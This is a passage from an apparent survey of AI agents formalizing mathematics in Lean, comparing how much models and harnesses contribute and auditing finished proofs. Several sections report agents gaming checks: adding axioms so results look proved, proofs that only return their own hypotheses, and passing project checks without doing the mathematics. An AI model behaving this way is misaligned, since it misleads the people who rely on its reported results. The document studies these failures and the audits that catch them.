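| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 2 constants | At least equal time and output tokens | 1 per constant | Much larger gains with tools, none without a blueprint |
| *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 textbook statements | Equal weighted tokens | Not reported | 77% with all parts, 51–64% with one removed |
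| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in the later run | 4 theorems in one paper | Unequal | 1 | All theorems proved instead of none |
| *TCSAlgBench* | GPT-5.5 | 398 problems | Equal calls, unequal tokens | 5 | About 2 to 3 points from decomposition |

On the Erdős problems, the harness mostly changed the cost. LeanMarathon's earlier version is the best example of a harness that changed what the agents could finish. More time would probably not have helped, because its errors accumulated and the blueprint got worse. AutoformBot's fixed task graph may be a milder case. In both systems, the agents could not properly correct a faulty plan. A lack of tools or guides seems more often to slow agents down, though a slow enough agent will also fail within any realistic budget.

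### From 200 lemmas to 30,000

The largest blueprint in these experiments had 204 definitions, lemmas and theorems. The Fermat proof had 29,511 theorem cards, so any conclusion about projects of that size is an extrapolation.

The harness probably matters more in a long project. In a search for a single proof, there is no code to merge and nobody else's definition to duplicate, so the parts of a harness that handle these problems can't help. The success of a basic loop on the Erdős problems is therefore poor evidence that the Fermat agents could have managed without Prove2Me. Cost differences also matter more. A fivefold difference is tolerable for a proof that costs $100, but it would add $1.2 million to a project like the Fermat run, whose output tokens were worth about $300,000 at list prices.

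The best design for a short project may be wrong for a long one. LeanMarathon keeps its whole blueprint in one file, which worked well at 14,592 lines but would not work at the Fermat proof's 13 million. Its refiner works between rounds of proving, and in the longest run it had to reopen one difficult lemma in ten rounds. In a project with thousands of lemmas, many would need repair at once, and most workers could end up waiting for the refiner. Prove2Me avoids this by letting any agent post a corrected statement at any time, but nobody has tested the two designs on the same project.

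## Experiments that change the model, or the model and the harness together

An experiment has to run several models in the same harness to show how much a better model adds. Arnal and colleagues ran such a comparison on AutoformBench, a set of 341 Lean tasks that they released in November 2026.

### Nine models in one harness

The tasks come from 24 advanced textbooks, lecture notes and papers. Mathematicians experienced in Lean wrote each target theorem and the definitions it needs, and a second expert checked their work. The agent also receives the source's proof in ordinary language, which it has to turn into Lean, building whatever theory Mathlib lacks. One agent proved Bézout's theorem, about the number of points where two curves meet, in 1,740 lines, including some of the algebra of how curves meet at a single point.

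All nine models ran in the same harness, with tools for editing files, running Lean and searching Mathlib, no internet access, and a limit of $200 per task. When a conversation neared the model's context limit, the harness had the model summarize it and continue from the summary. If an agent gave up before spending a tenth of its budget, the harness prompted it to keep working.

| Model | Tasks solved (of 341) | Solved before first giving up | Solved before the first summary |
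|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 269 | 281 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 211 | 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 184 | 176 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 181 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 141 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 138 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 162 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 146 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Astra solved 82% of the tasks and Opus 4.8, released 14 weeks earlier, solved 44%. Each model had only one run per task, but luck probably explains little of the gap. When Arnal and colleagues ran Sol and Gemini three times on 72 of the tasks, each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them.

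The models did differ in one setting, the amount of reasoning they do before each step. Sol solved 201 tasks at the very high setting it ran at, but only 114 at medium. The setting mattered much less for Opus 5, which solved 211 at "max" and 204 at "high". Opus 4.8 also ran at "high", so the fairest comparison of the two Opus models is 204 against 150, although "high" may not mean the same amount of computing for both.

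### A shared limit

All nine models solved the same 129 tasks, and no model solved any of another 59. In a typical pair of models, the lower-scoring one solved only two tasks that the higher-scoring one missed. Astra solved 66 tasks that no other model did and missed only one that any other model solved. The stronger models therefore solved nearly everything the weaker ones did, plus harder tasks.

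Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the field of mathematics than on a model's ability to build missing theory. Their best evidence is that the longer Astra's proof of a task was, the fewer models solved that task, with a correlation of −0.84. Supporting definitions and lemmas make up about 94% of the code that these proofs rely on. They also found little sign that models specialize by field. Only Astra solved any of the three tasks on matrix concentration, but it also had the best or equal best score in every other source.

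Results still depend a good deal on the mathematical field. Astra solved all 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of 27 on elliptic curves, while Opus 4.8 solved 21 of the statistics tasks and 4 of those on elliptic curves. This is probably because some fields need much more theory that Mathlib lacks, but Arnal and colleagues did not test this explanation against the other one.

They also point out that the average success rate was 66.4% on tasks with one proof to fill in and 32.5% on tasks with several. This is weaker evidence, because a task counts as solved only if the agent completes every proof. A typical task with several proofs has five. If the agent had an independent 66.4% chance of completing each one, it would complete all five only 13% of the time, so the actual drop is smaller than this calculation predicts.

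### What the common harness added

The same harness helped some models more than others. If each run had ended when the agent first gave up, DeepSeek would have lost 39 tasks and Gemini 41, while Opus 4.8 would have lost none and moved from last place to sixth. Some models depended even more on the summaries. DeepSeek solved 101 of its 180 tasks after its first summary, but none of Astra's solutions needed one. For DeepSeek and Astra, the interaction between model and harness is negative.

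A harness that prompted the model to keep working might have raised the scores further. Of the 1,369 failed runs, 1,327 ended because the model stopped with money left to spend.

Arnal and colleagues also tested Sol and Gemini on 230 of the tasks with a single request per task, no tools and no second try. Sol solved 2.6% and Gemini 1.3%, compared with 70.9% and 64.3% in the full harness. Going from Gemini alone to Sol in the full harness therefore adds about 70 points. The averaged split, which takes the mean of each part's gain over the two orders of upgrading, attributes about 66 of those points to the harness and 4 to the model. The harness's share is this large partly because Sol and Gemini are fairly close in strength and a single reply is a very weak baseline.

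Most of the harness's contribution was feedback from Lean. On the panel of 72 tasks, Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools but only 4 without the two that run Lean. Gemini solved 36 to 38 with all its tools and only 1 without those two. Removing the Mathlib search tool made little difference, because the agents could search the library's files directly.

Once a harness provides this feedback, switching to another may add little. Opus 5 solved 218 tasks in Claude Code and 211 in the common harness, a difference that could be due to chance. On 18 of the 20 tasks it solved only in Claude Code, Opus 5 had followed the same mathematical approach in the common harness but stopped too early. By comparison, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 at the "high" setting raised the number of solved tasks by 54.

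The textbook's own proofs hardly helped. At the "high" setting, Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with them and 200 without. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong mathematical knowledge. In the study of analytic constants, by contrast, agents made no progress without a human blueprint. A model is more likely to know a textbook proof than a route to a new bound. For the textbook tasks, people had also already written the Lean statements and definitions, which is a large part of planning a formalization.

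AutoformBench leaves out the problems of a large team, since each task has its own workspace and a single agent.

### Training a model and evolving its harness by turns

Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, improved a model and its harness together. They started from Leanstral-1.5, an open-weight model with 119 billion parameters that its developer, Mistral, had already trained to write Lean. After some initial preparation, they repeated a cycle:

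1. **Improve the harness while the model stays fixed.** A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, reads the records of earlier runs and rewrites the harness. The new version runs on 300 training problems, and Jana and colleagues accept it if its average reward beats the best so far. They also keep a record of rejected versions, so that the coding agent can avoid the same mistakes.
2. **Train the model while the harness stays fixed.** The model makes eight attempts at each training problem inside the new harness. Reinforcement learning then makes the better attempts more likely.
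3. **Test the new pair on other problems.** If the average reward hasn't improved enough, Jana and colleagues go back to the previous model and harness.

Partial success earns a partial reward. A file that doesn't compile gets 0.05, a complete proof of the wrong theorem 0.30, the right theorem with an unfinished proof 0.50, and a full solution between 0.90 and 1. The training compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group of eight. If all eight failed and every failure got 0, no attempt would be above average and the model would learn nothing from the group. With partial rewards, if four attempts don't compile and four state the right theorem without finishing the proof, the average is 0.275. The better four are 0.225 above it, so the model learns to make attempts like them.

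The evolved harness limits library searches until the agent has written a draft theorem, and it warns the agent when time is running out. When the agent stops, the harness compiles the file and returns any errors, up to three times. It also shows the agent its Lean statement beside the original theorem for a final comparison. Opus 5 rewrote the harness to add these features, so part of the harness's contribution comes from a much stronger model than Leanstral.

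### Separating the training from the harness

Jana and colleagues tested AIProver on 771 theorems with no public Lean version. Of these, 700 come from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 71 from a textbook on bounded arithmetic. The agent receives a theorem and proof in ordinary language and must write both the Lean statement and the proof. A result counts only if Lean accepts it, the proof is complete, and two language-model judges agree that the Lean statement is faithful to the original theorem. Each system gets four attempts per theorem and needs to succeed only once.

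| Model | Harness | Compiles | Faithful and complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral | Its own tools | 27.4% | 12.6% |
| Leanstral | Starting harness | 57.6% | 15.7% |
| Leanstral | Harness evolved for Leanstral | 84.4% | 22.6% |
| Leanstral after fine-tuning only | Starting harness | 30.6% | 3.4% |
| Leanstral after fine-tuning only | Harness evolved for Leanstral | 60.4% | 3.5% |
| Fully trained model | Harness evolved further | 94.8% | 36.7% |

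The main result is the rise from 15.7% to 36.7%. The first 6.9 points came from evolving the harness, since the model stayed the same. That brought Leanstral to 22.6%, slightly above the 21.5% it reached in OpenGauss, Math, Inc.'s open-source harness. The other 14.1 points came from training the model and changing the harness further, and no run separates their effects.

Jana and colleagues don't report a score for the fully trained model in the starting harness. If that score is x, and we ignore the later changes to the harness, the averaged split gives the harness ½(22.6 − 15.7) + ½(36.7 − x) points. If training helped as much in the starting harness as in the evolved one, x would be 29.8, and the harness would get 7 of the 21 points and training 14. If training helped only in the evolved harness, x would be 15.7, and the harness would get 14 points and training 7.

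The fine-tuning results suggest that a model and its harness have to fit each other. Before reinforcement learning, Jana and colleagues fine-tuned Leanstral on pairs of ordinary and formal mathematics, without any tool use, so that it would represent both versions of a theorem similarly. The fine-tuned model did much worse in both harnesses. The evolved harness had added 6.9 points for the original model but added only 0.1 for the fine-tuned one. Jana and colleagues attribute this to the model lacking the working habits that Mistral had trained into Leanstral, and say that reinforcement learning inside the harness supplied them. They don't report results for reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning may not have been necessary.

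### AIProver as a skill for Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex can also use AIProver as a skill. The coding agent plans the formalization, splits it up if needed and checks the statements, while AIProver writes the Lean code and searches for proofs. This division suits AIProver because it is weak at checking its own statements. In single attempts at 509 hard training problems, it solved 205 but produced a complete proof of the wrong theorem for another 173. Five rounds of harness evolution aimed at teaching it to judge its own statements all failed.

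On the same 771 theorems, the skill greatly improved both agents:

| | Alone | With AIProver |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.1% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 41.9% | 79.8% |

The lowest and highest scores differ by 45.7 points. The skill added 28.3 points to Codex and 37.9 to Claude Code, so its share of that difference is the average, 33.1. Choosing Claude Code over Codex added 7.8 points without the skill and 17.4 with it, so the agent's share is 12.6, again the average. The skill added 9.6 points more to Claude Code, the stronger agent, than to Codex (the interaction). This may be because Claude Code was better at the planning and checking that the skill left to the agent.

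The 33-point and 13-point differences can't be credited separately to the harness and the model, because Claude Code and Codex each have their own harness, and choosing between them changes both the model and the harness. When Opus 5 and Sol each had to answer in a single reply, without a coding agent, Sol scored slightly higher, by 25.2% to 23.0%. Claude Code's lead could come from its harness, from Opus 5 being better at long tasks, or from Anthropic's training of the model inside the product.

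The skill isn't purely a harness either, because it contains the trained model. It also gave the coding agents a Lean checker, which they lacked when working alone. Claude Code alone averaged only 1.8 turns per attempt, so the baseline was close to a single reply. The skill's instructions also include a rule from the "evaluation judge" that a proof consisting only of `trivial` doesn't count. Based on the costs that Jana and colleagues report, using AIProver raised the cost of an attempt from about $0.81 to $1.55 with Claude Code and from about $0.53 to $0.85 with Codex.

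The split also changes with the harness and the models. Jana and colleagues ran enough other combinations to calculate four more:

| Agents or models compared | Harness added | Scores without it | Scores with it | Harness's share | Agent's or model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (Sol), Claude Code (Opus 5) | AIProver | 34.1%, 41.9% | 62.4%, 79.8% | 33.1 points | 12.6 points |
| Codex (Sol), Claude Code (Opus 5) | Numina-Lean-Agent | 34.1%, 41.9% | 44.5%, 72.5% | 20.5 points | 17.9 points |
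| Codex (Sol), Claude Code (Opus 5) | OpenGauss | 34.1%, 41.9% | 41.9%, 54.3% | 10.1 points | 10.1 points |
| Opus 4.7, Opus 5 (both in Claude Code) | OpenGauss | 14.8%, 41.9% | 27.4%, 54.3% | 12.5 points | 27.0 points |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol (both in Codex) | OpenGauss | 22.8%, 34.1% | 20.4%, 41.9% | 2.7 points | 16.4 points |

With the same two agents, the agent accounts for 28% to 50% of the total gain, depending on the harness added. The last two rows come closer to testing the model itself, since each compares models within one coding agent, and in both the newer model accounts for most of the gain. OpenGauss raised each Claude model's score by about 12 points, so the interaction between model and harness was almost zero for that pair. It slightly lowered GPT-5.5's score but raised Sol's by 7.8 points.

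Numina-Lean-Agent added 30.6 points to Claude Code, most of what AIProver added. Jana and colleagues describe it as Claude Code with Lean skills. If it used no extra model, comparing it with AIProver could show how much of AIProver's benefit depends on the trained model. But their cost accounts list it among the systems that ran Leanstral, so it may have used an extra model.

### The open model against Claude Code

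On its own, AIProver scored 36.7%, compared with 41.9% for plain Claude Code with Opus 5. Both scores count faithful statements with complete proofs on the same 771 theorems, with four attempts at each. A much smaller open model in a harness built for it came within about five points of a frontier model in a general-purpose harness, at $0.32 per attempt instead of $0.81. In number theory, the smaller model was ahead, 67% to 57%.

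Without tools, Leanstral had scored 3.0% and Opus 5 had scored 23.0%, so training and a better harness closed most of a 20-point gap. But Claude Code had no Lean checker in that comparison, and a specialized harness can make up for a weaker model only when the stronger model lacks one. Claude Code reached 54.3% with OpenGauss and 72.5% with Numina-Lean-Agent.

The test may also favor AIProver slightly. Jana and colleagues write that the Mizar test theorems come from different articles than the training theorems. But according to their appendix, the test set draws on every available article in set theory, model theory and logic, and the remaining theorems went into the training set. The model may therefore have trained on theorems closely related to some of the test theorems.

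### Reinforcement learning against recursive inference

Tan's thesis also reports experiments with both training and a better harness, on proofs about software. Reinforcement learning on open models raised scores by 21 points in Dafny, and a harness that recursively splits proofs raised them by 23 points in Lean, using GPT-5.3 Codex. The gains were similar, but the models, languages and tasks all differed. The language alone could matter a lot. On a benchmark that Tan cites, ordinary language models verify 82% of the Dafny tasks but only 27% of the Lean ones.

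The Lean half does show that the harness's gain came from splitting a proof into smaller parts. Simple error repair had failed to prove that a program joins two lists correctly. The system proved separately that the result has the right length, that the first list's entries are in place, and that the second list's are too, and then combined the three facts.

But splitting proofs was not enough on its own. On the 26 pilot tasks, simple repair solved 12. A version that split each proof once without much repair solved 7, and adding repair raised this to 14. A version with recursive splitting, repair and checks on progress solved 17. The final version, which replaced some tools with an agent that reviews proofs, solved 18. Adding tools to the simple repair loop lowered its score from 12 to 6. Similarly, in AutoformBench, feedback from Lean was essential and a special search tool was almost unnecessary.

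The better results cost more. Simple repair cost about $19 in total, the version that solved 17 tasks about $44, and the final version, which solved one more, about $133. That extra proof added about $89 to the total, and with so few tasks, it could easily be luck.

The gain also disappeared on harder tasks. Tan built a second test from the verification of a cryptography library that Signal uses. On 30 of its tasks, simple repair solved 3, repair with Lean tools solved 5, and the recursive harness solved 2. The recursive harness often spent its budget splitting the proof in ways that didn't work.

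To compare the effects of training and the harness directly, Tan could run one of the Dafny models before and after training, testing each version with both simple repair and recursive splitting. Those four runs would fill the two-by-two table in a single language.

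## Audits of the finished proofs

How much credit the model and the harness deserve depends on what counts as success. In the AIProver experiments, the evolved harness raised a fine-tuned model's score by about 30 points when success meant code that compiles, but by only 0.1 points when it meant faithful statements with complete proofs.

An audit of a finished proof can check whether the kernel accepts it, whether the final statement is the intended one, whether the intermediate results are faithful and general, and whether other people can build on the code. The Fermat proof does very well on the first two criteria and much less well on the others.

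### Does the kernel accept it?

In his Xena post of November 2026, Buzzard gives four questions to ask about a Lean repository before believing that a theorem "is checked in Lean", particularly if AI wrote the code. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and the second is whether the code compiles. Someone other than the author has to compile it, preferably in a sandbox, since unknown code could in theory delete files.

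An audit has to check more than whether a proof compiles, because the proof may rest on an extra axiom. The security company Trail of Bits used a bug in Lean to make a false proof look as if Lean had checked it (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The command `#print axioms` still exposed the problem by listing an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. That axiom comes from `native_decide`, a tactic that proves a statement by running compiled code, so anyone who relies on the result has to trust the compiler as well as Lean's kernel.

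Listing axioms can't reveal a bug in the kernel. Buzzard mentions one from last summer. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the kernel failed to check certain unused parameters in the definition of a new type, which made it possible to prove a falsehood, and from it anything else. The bug could be triggered only through metaprogramming, using code that sends definitions directly to the kernel and bypasses Lean's ordinary checks. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report.

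Checking a proof with a second kernel is the usual protection against such bugs, but it would not have been enough here. The original repository, on the Collatz conjecture, also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different language. Anthropic later used nanoda on the Fermat proof.

Buzzard rejects both the view that Lean code makes a paper definitely correct and the view that kernel bugs make Lean code nearly worthless. Some people expect a serious failure soon, and one public bet, *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager*, is that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator, the tool that checks a proof against a reference statement, and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

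### Is the final statement the intended one?

*Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) recounts OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026. Buzzard counts 290 results that come with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. That leaves about 250 of the 722 papers, or 35%, with Lean code that may cover the main result.

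In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count open problems instead of papers. They found a complete Lean certificate for 42% of 372 problems, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. Buzzard wrote a month later that people still hadn't checked this systematically, though he had no reason to expect failures.

OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean code made papers more reliable. About 60% of the papers lack Lean code, so three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in five.

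A statement can be hard to check even when its proof is available. Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard reports that the file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and that the statement's meaning depends on definitions in about 5,600 of those lines. He had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

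That argument works for a wrong definition that leaves a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof could compile. But if a wrong definition added something to the list, the theorem would still be true, only weaker, and the proof would still compile.

The most reliable check is to compare the theorem's statement with a reference statement that people already trust. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because Mathlib contained one. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a Lean user argued for writing reference statements in files that import only Mathlib, so that everyone has a clear target. But a theorem about objects that Mathlib lacks needs new definitions first, and someone has to check those.

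Prove2Me's method of translating Lean code back into ordinary mathematics helps people who can't read Lean. Chen and colleagues show that the translation of a statement about Erdős problem 390 spelled out details a reader could easily miss, such as that the statement covered the case n = 0 and allowed two finite sets to be completely unrelated.

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests a statement by changing it. Take the theorem (n − m) + m = n for natural numbers with m ≤ n. If a reviewer drops the condition m ≤ n, the tool finds the counterexample n = 0, m = 1. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so the left side becomes 1, which shows that the condition is necessary. If the original proof still worked without a condition, the reviewer would want to know why it was there. The tool also replaces the conclusion with a false statement. If that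 version can be proved, the hypotheses contradict each other and the theorem is vacuous. On 1,527 labelled statements, 88% to 96% of those flagged by this kind of evidence were unfaithful.

### How AutoformBot grades a textbook

People can read one final theorem, but not the 4,007 target statements in AutoformBot's 26 books. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* describes a grading system with three stages:

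1. The project must compile, and its files may not contain certain metaprogramming commands that could make the code misleading.
2. An agent finds the Lean declaration that corresponds to each statement in the book.
3. Three language-model judges each give the declaration a score from 0 to 5. One grades faithfulness, another the integrity of the proof and the third the quality of the code. The declaration passes only if it scores at least 3 from every judge.

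To prevent generous grading, the instructions cap the faithfulness score at 2 if the judge describes any discrepancy as "significant" or "meaningful" in its explanation. But only one of the three judges grades faithfulness, so the other two won't necessarily catch its mistakes.

The judges can also trace dependencies with a program inside Lean that lists what every declaration uses. This lets them find an axiom several lemmas below a theorem that looks complete. The program also attaches any of ten warning tags to a declaration, for instance when a proof merely returns one of its own hypotheses, and each tag carries over to every target that depends on that declaration. Agents sometimes pass a project's checks without doing the mathematics. The tags make this easier to notice, although some tagged patterns are legitimate.

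AutoformBot's 71% success rate can include statements whose proofs rely on other targets with incomplete proofs. If a correct proof uses another target whose own proof contains a `sorry`, the system counts the first target as a success and the second as a failure.

Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed the code for Stanley's notes, on which the system had passed 37 of 39 targets. They accepted most of it but rejected the last two results, on eigenvalues and on counting walks in a graph, because both depended on axioms the agents had added. The definition of an eigenvector also wrongly allowed the zero vector, which satisfies the eigenvector equation for every number. Elsewhere, the agents assumed a formula they should have proved.

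The agents corrected the source in places. One theorem in the notes, as printed, implies that (3 + 4i)/5 is a root of unity, which is false. The Lean version adds the missing condition. The reviewers concluded that most of the work was solid but that the hardest statements were not formalized faithfully. A 95% success rate does not show this, because it gives routine lemmas and main theorems equal weight.

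### How often judges are wrong

Judges matter because code that compiles may not faithfully express the original statement. Che and colleagues cite a test on 227 graduate-level statements in which an agent with GPT-5.2 wrote compiling code for 87.2% but faithful code for only 57.7%. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found a similar gap among statements that a system had proved. About 74% were true and not trivial, but only about 43% captured the original problem. The 43% figure is an estimate from 45 examples that one person checked.

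The judges' measured accuracy varies. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, two experts agreed with a judge on 18 of 20 statements, but in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), one human reviewer agreed with the model judges on only 43 of 58 (74%).

Human checks are still needed when two models agree. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used Gemini 3.7 Flash and a GPT model to judge whether 225 suspect statements were faithful to the original problems. The models agreed on 90.7% of the statements, and both judged 17 faithful. When the researchers pointed out that each of those 17 problems has one answer while its Lean version accepted two, both models reversed all 17 verdicts. Both may have missed a real fault, which would mean they share a blind spot, or they may have changed their answers to match the researchers' view, which would mean their verdicts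 depend on how someone asks.

### The ODE textbook and two other libraries

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* applied such judges to whole projects. The team had a coding agent formalize a textbook on numerical methods for ordinary differential equations (ODEs), a subject that Mathlib hardly covers. The agent fully proved 84 of 175 statements and left 12 more with a `sorry`. The team then graded the result, OpenMath, along with RepoProver's combinatorics textbook and a library from *M2F* (2026), another system for formalizing mathematical texts.

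The judge checked whether the Lean version of each statement implies the textbook version, and whether the textbook version implies the Lean version. If the Lean version does not imply the textbook version, it counts as "different", usually because it is too weak. In a second test, one model translated the Lean code back into ordinary language without seeing the book, and another model compared the translation with the book.

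| | OpenMath | M2F | RepoProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements judged directly | 95 | 1,864 | 1,438 |
| Different, by direct comparison | 42% | 25% | 18% |
| Different, by translation back | 40% | 26% | 19% |
| Agreement between the two tests | 73% | 75% | 78% |

The experts found three common faults in OpenMath. Some Lean statements covered only part of a textbook statement, some added a hypothesis, and some restricted the range. For example, one theorem holds for matrices of any size n, but the agent proved seven separate theorems for n = 1 to 7.

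The judge was sometimes too strict. For example, the textbook calls a matrix power-bounded if some constant bounds all its powers, while the Lean definition takes the constant as an input. This is a normal convention in Mathlib, but the judge marked the definition as different. The experts rejected two of the ten "different" verdicts they checked. If that rate holds throughout, the true figure for OpenMath is about 34% instead of 42%, though an estimate based on ten verdicts is very uncertain.

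The two tests often disagree about which statements are faulty, although their totals are similar. On RepoProver, they agreed on 78% of statements, while two tests that each flagged 18% or 19% at random would agree on about 70%. These figures imply that only about 8% of the statements were flagged by both tests. The team takes the similar totals as a sign that the rates are not an artifact of the judges. The overall rate may be roughly right, but the disagreement weakens that inference.

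M2F's 25% mostly shows how often the Lean code differs from M2F's own description of it. For all but 30 of the 1,864 statements, the judge compared the code with that description, not with the original book. The 25% therefore doesn't contradict the M2F team's report that it checked by hand every statement it used as a proof target in its main comparison and found nothing to correct.

### The intermediate results in the Fermat proof

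Anthropic says that the deep theorems in the Fermat code, including those of Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell, appear only in the special cases the argument needs. For example, Buzzard reports in his first reading for Xena that the code develops just enough of Mazur's theory to show that a Frey curve has no point of order p for primes p ≥ 17. A mathematician who needs Mazur's full theorem for some other curve can't cite it from this code.

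The agents had good reason to restrict their theorems. On 10 August, one agent examined a lemma that another agent had expected to take days to prove. It noticed that proving the lemma for general curves required all of Ribet's level lowering, which would take months by the project's estimate, but that the Frey curve allowed a shortcut.

Asher used two AI agents to compare the code with the original papers. For each selected part, one agent listed where the code matched the paper and where it differed, and the second checked that report against both. This has the same weakness as other methods that use models as judges, but Asher links every comparison to a fixed version of the code and a page of the paper, so readers can check it.

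The most interesting difference is in the definition of "modular". The exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor defines a modular curve geometrically, for example by a map onto it from a standard curve. In the Lean definition, a curve is modular if the numbers obtained by counting its points modulo each prime match the coefficients of a modular form at all but finitely many primes. Asher didn't find a theorem in the code that connects the two definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't depend on such a theorem, since its statement doesn't mention modularity, but someone who wanted the geometric map would have to prove the connection. None of the differences Asher examined was a mathematical error.

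A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's result that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. A Lean proof that differs from the written one still establishes the theorem if the formal statement is right, but it doesn't show that the argument in the paper, which is what most mathematicians will read, is correct. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. This worst-case result doesn't prevent people from checking a particular paper.

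### Can others build on the code?

Anthropic says that most of the Fermat code is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Almost a fifth of its lines are generated boilerplate. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files with a median length of 63 lines, compared with 186 lines in Mathlib. He thinks this is probably because Prove2Me puts statements and proofs in separate files. Two files for each of the 29,511 theorem cards would make 59,022, which is close to his count.

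The restricted theorems also reduce what people can learn from the code. Lee (2026) points out in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a formal proof makes it easy to try a stronger claim, for example by changing a 38 to a 37 and seeing which steps break in Lean. This works best when the lemmas are general and readable.

The ODE study measured reuse inside a library. When RepoProver's textbook relies on an earlier result, the Lean proof refers to that result only 45% of the time. The team examined 30 such missing links from the two textbook projects. In 24, the proof used a Mathlib lemma instead, which is usually better. In only four had the agents proved the result again by another route.

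Finished proofs can also stop working when Lean is updated. The experts who reviewed Stanley's notes found that the code worked with Lean 4.28 but not with 4.30, and the project contained no warning about this. Someone has to keep updating a library so that other people can use it, but most benchmarks don't reward code that is easy to update. For example, the AI formalization leaderboard on Lean's website accepts any correct solution that passes comparator, and its organizers say they are not trying to measure readability or reuse.

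### Tracing defects to the harness or the model

The Fermat code has so many small files because of the harness. Prove2Me requires them, and a better model would have produced just as many for the same set of cards. Much of the boilerplate probably comes from the harness too, because each card has its own list of imports.

The duplication in the code probably also comes partly from the harness, because agents prove cards in isolation and can't search the small lemmas in each other's proofs.

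However, this inference is weaker because agents also repeat work when they can see what already exists. RepoProver's agents shared one repository and still defined the same objects more than once. Gauss proved special cases of results that were already in Mathlib. The Fermat agents could have posted useful lemmas as separate cards, so a model with better judgement might have duplicated less on the same platform. Some of the code also came from earlier attempts that didn't use Prove2Me. A fair test would give one model the same branch of the proof twice, with and without a search tool that covers the small lemmas, and compare the number of repeated lines.

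The agents seem to have proved restricted theorems because of the task, rather than because of the model or the harness. People asked for Fermat's Last Theorem, and special cases of Mazur's and Ribet's theorems were enough to prove it. If people had also made the general forms official goals, the same agents in the same harness would have had to prove them or fail. It is unknown whether they could have proved them.

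Both the model and the harness contribute to unfaithful statements, because the model writes the statements and the harness determines whether anyone checks them. Before *Fyan* (2026), a system that combines human and AI work, had a check on meaning, it accepted statements in a numerical analysis library if the code compiled and the proofs were complete. Comparing the final theorems with the drafts from before the proofs showed that the mathematics of some had changed, including a theorem on error bounds for a family of methods for solving differential equations. A check on meaning might have caught such changes without a different model.

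In the ODE study, OpenMath used Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than RepoProver's Opus 4.5, but more than twice as many of its statements differed from the book, so the model's age can't explain the gap. The team suggests that the cause is Mathlib's poor coverage of numerical analysis. But RepoProver also had reviewers who compared every change with the textbook, while OpenMath's evaluator mainly scored progress. Because both the subject and the harness differed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gap.
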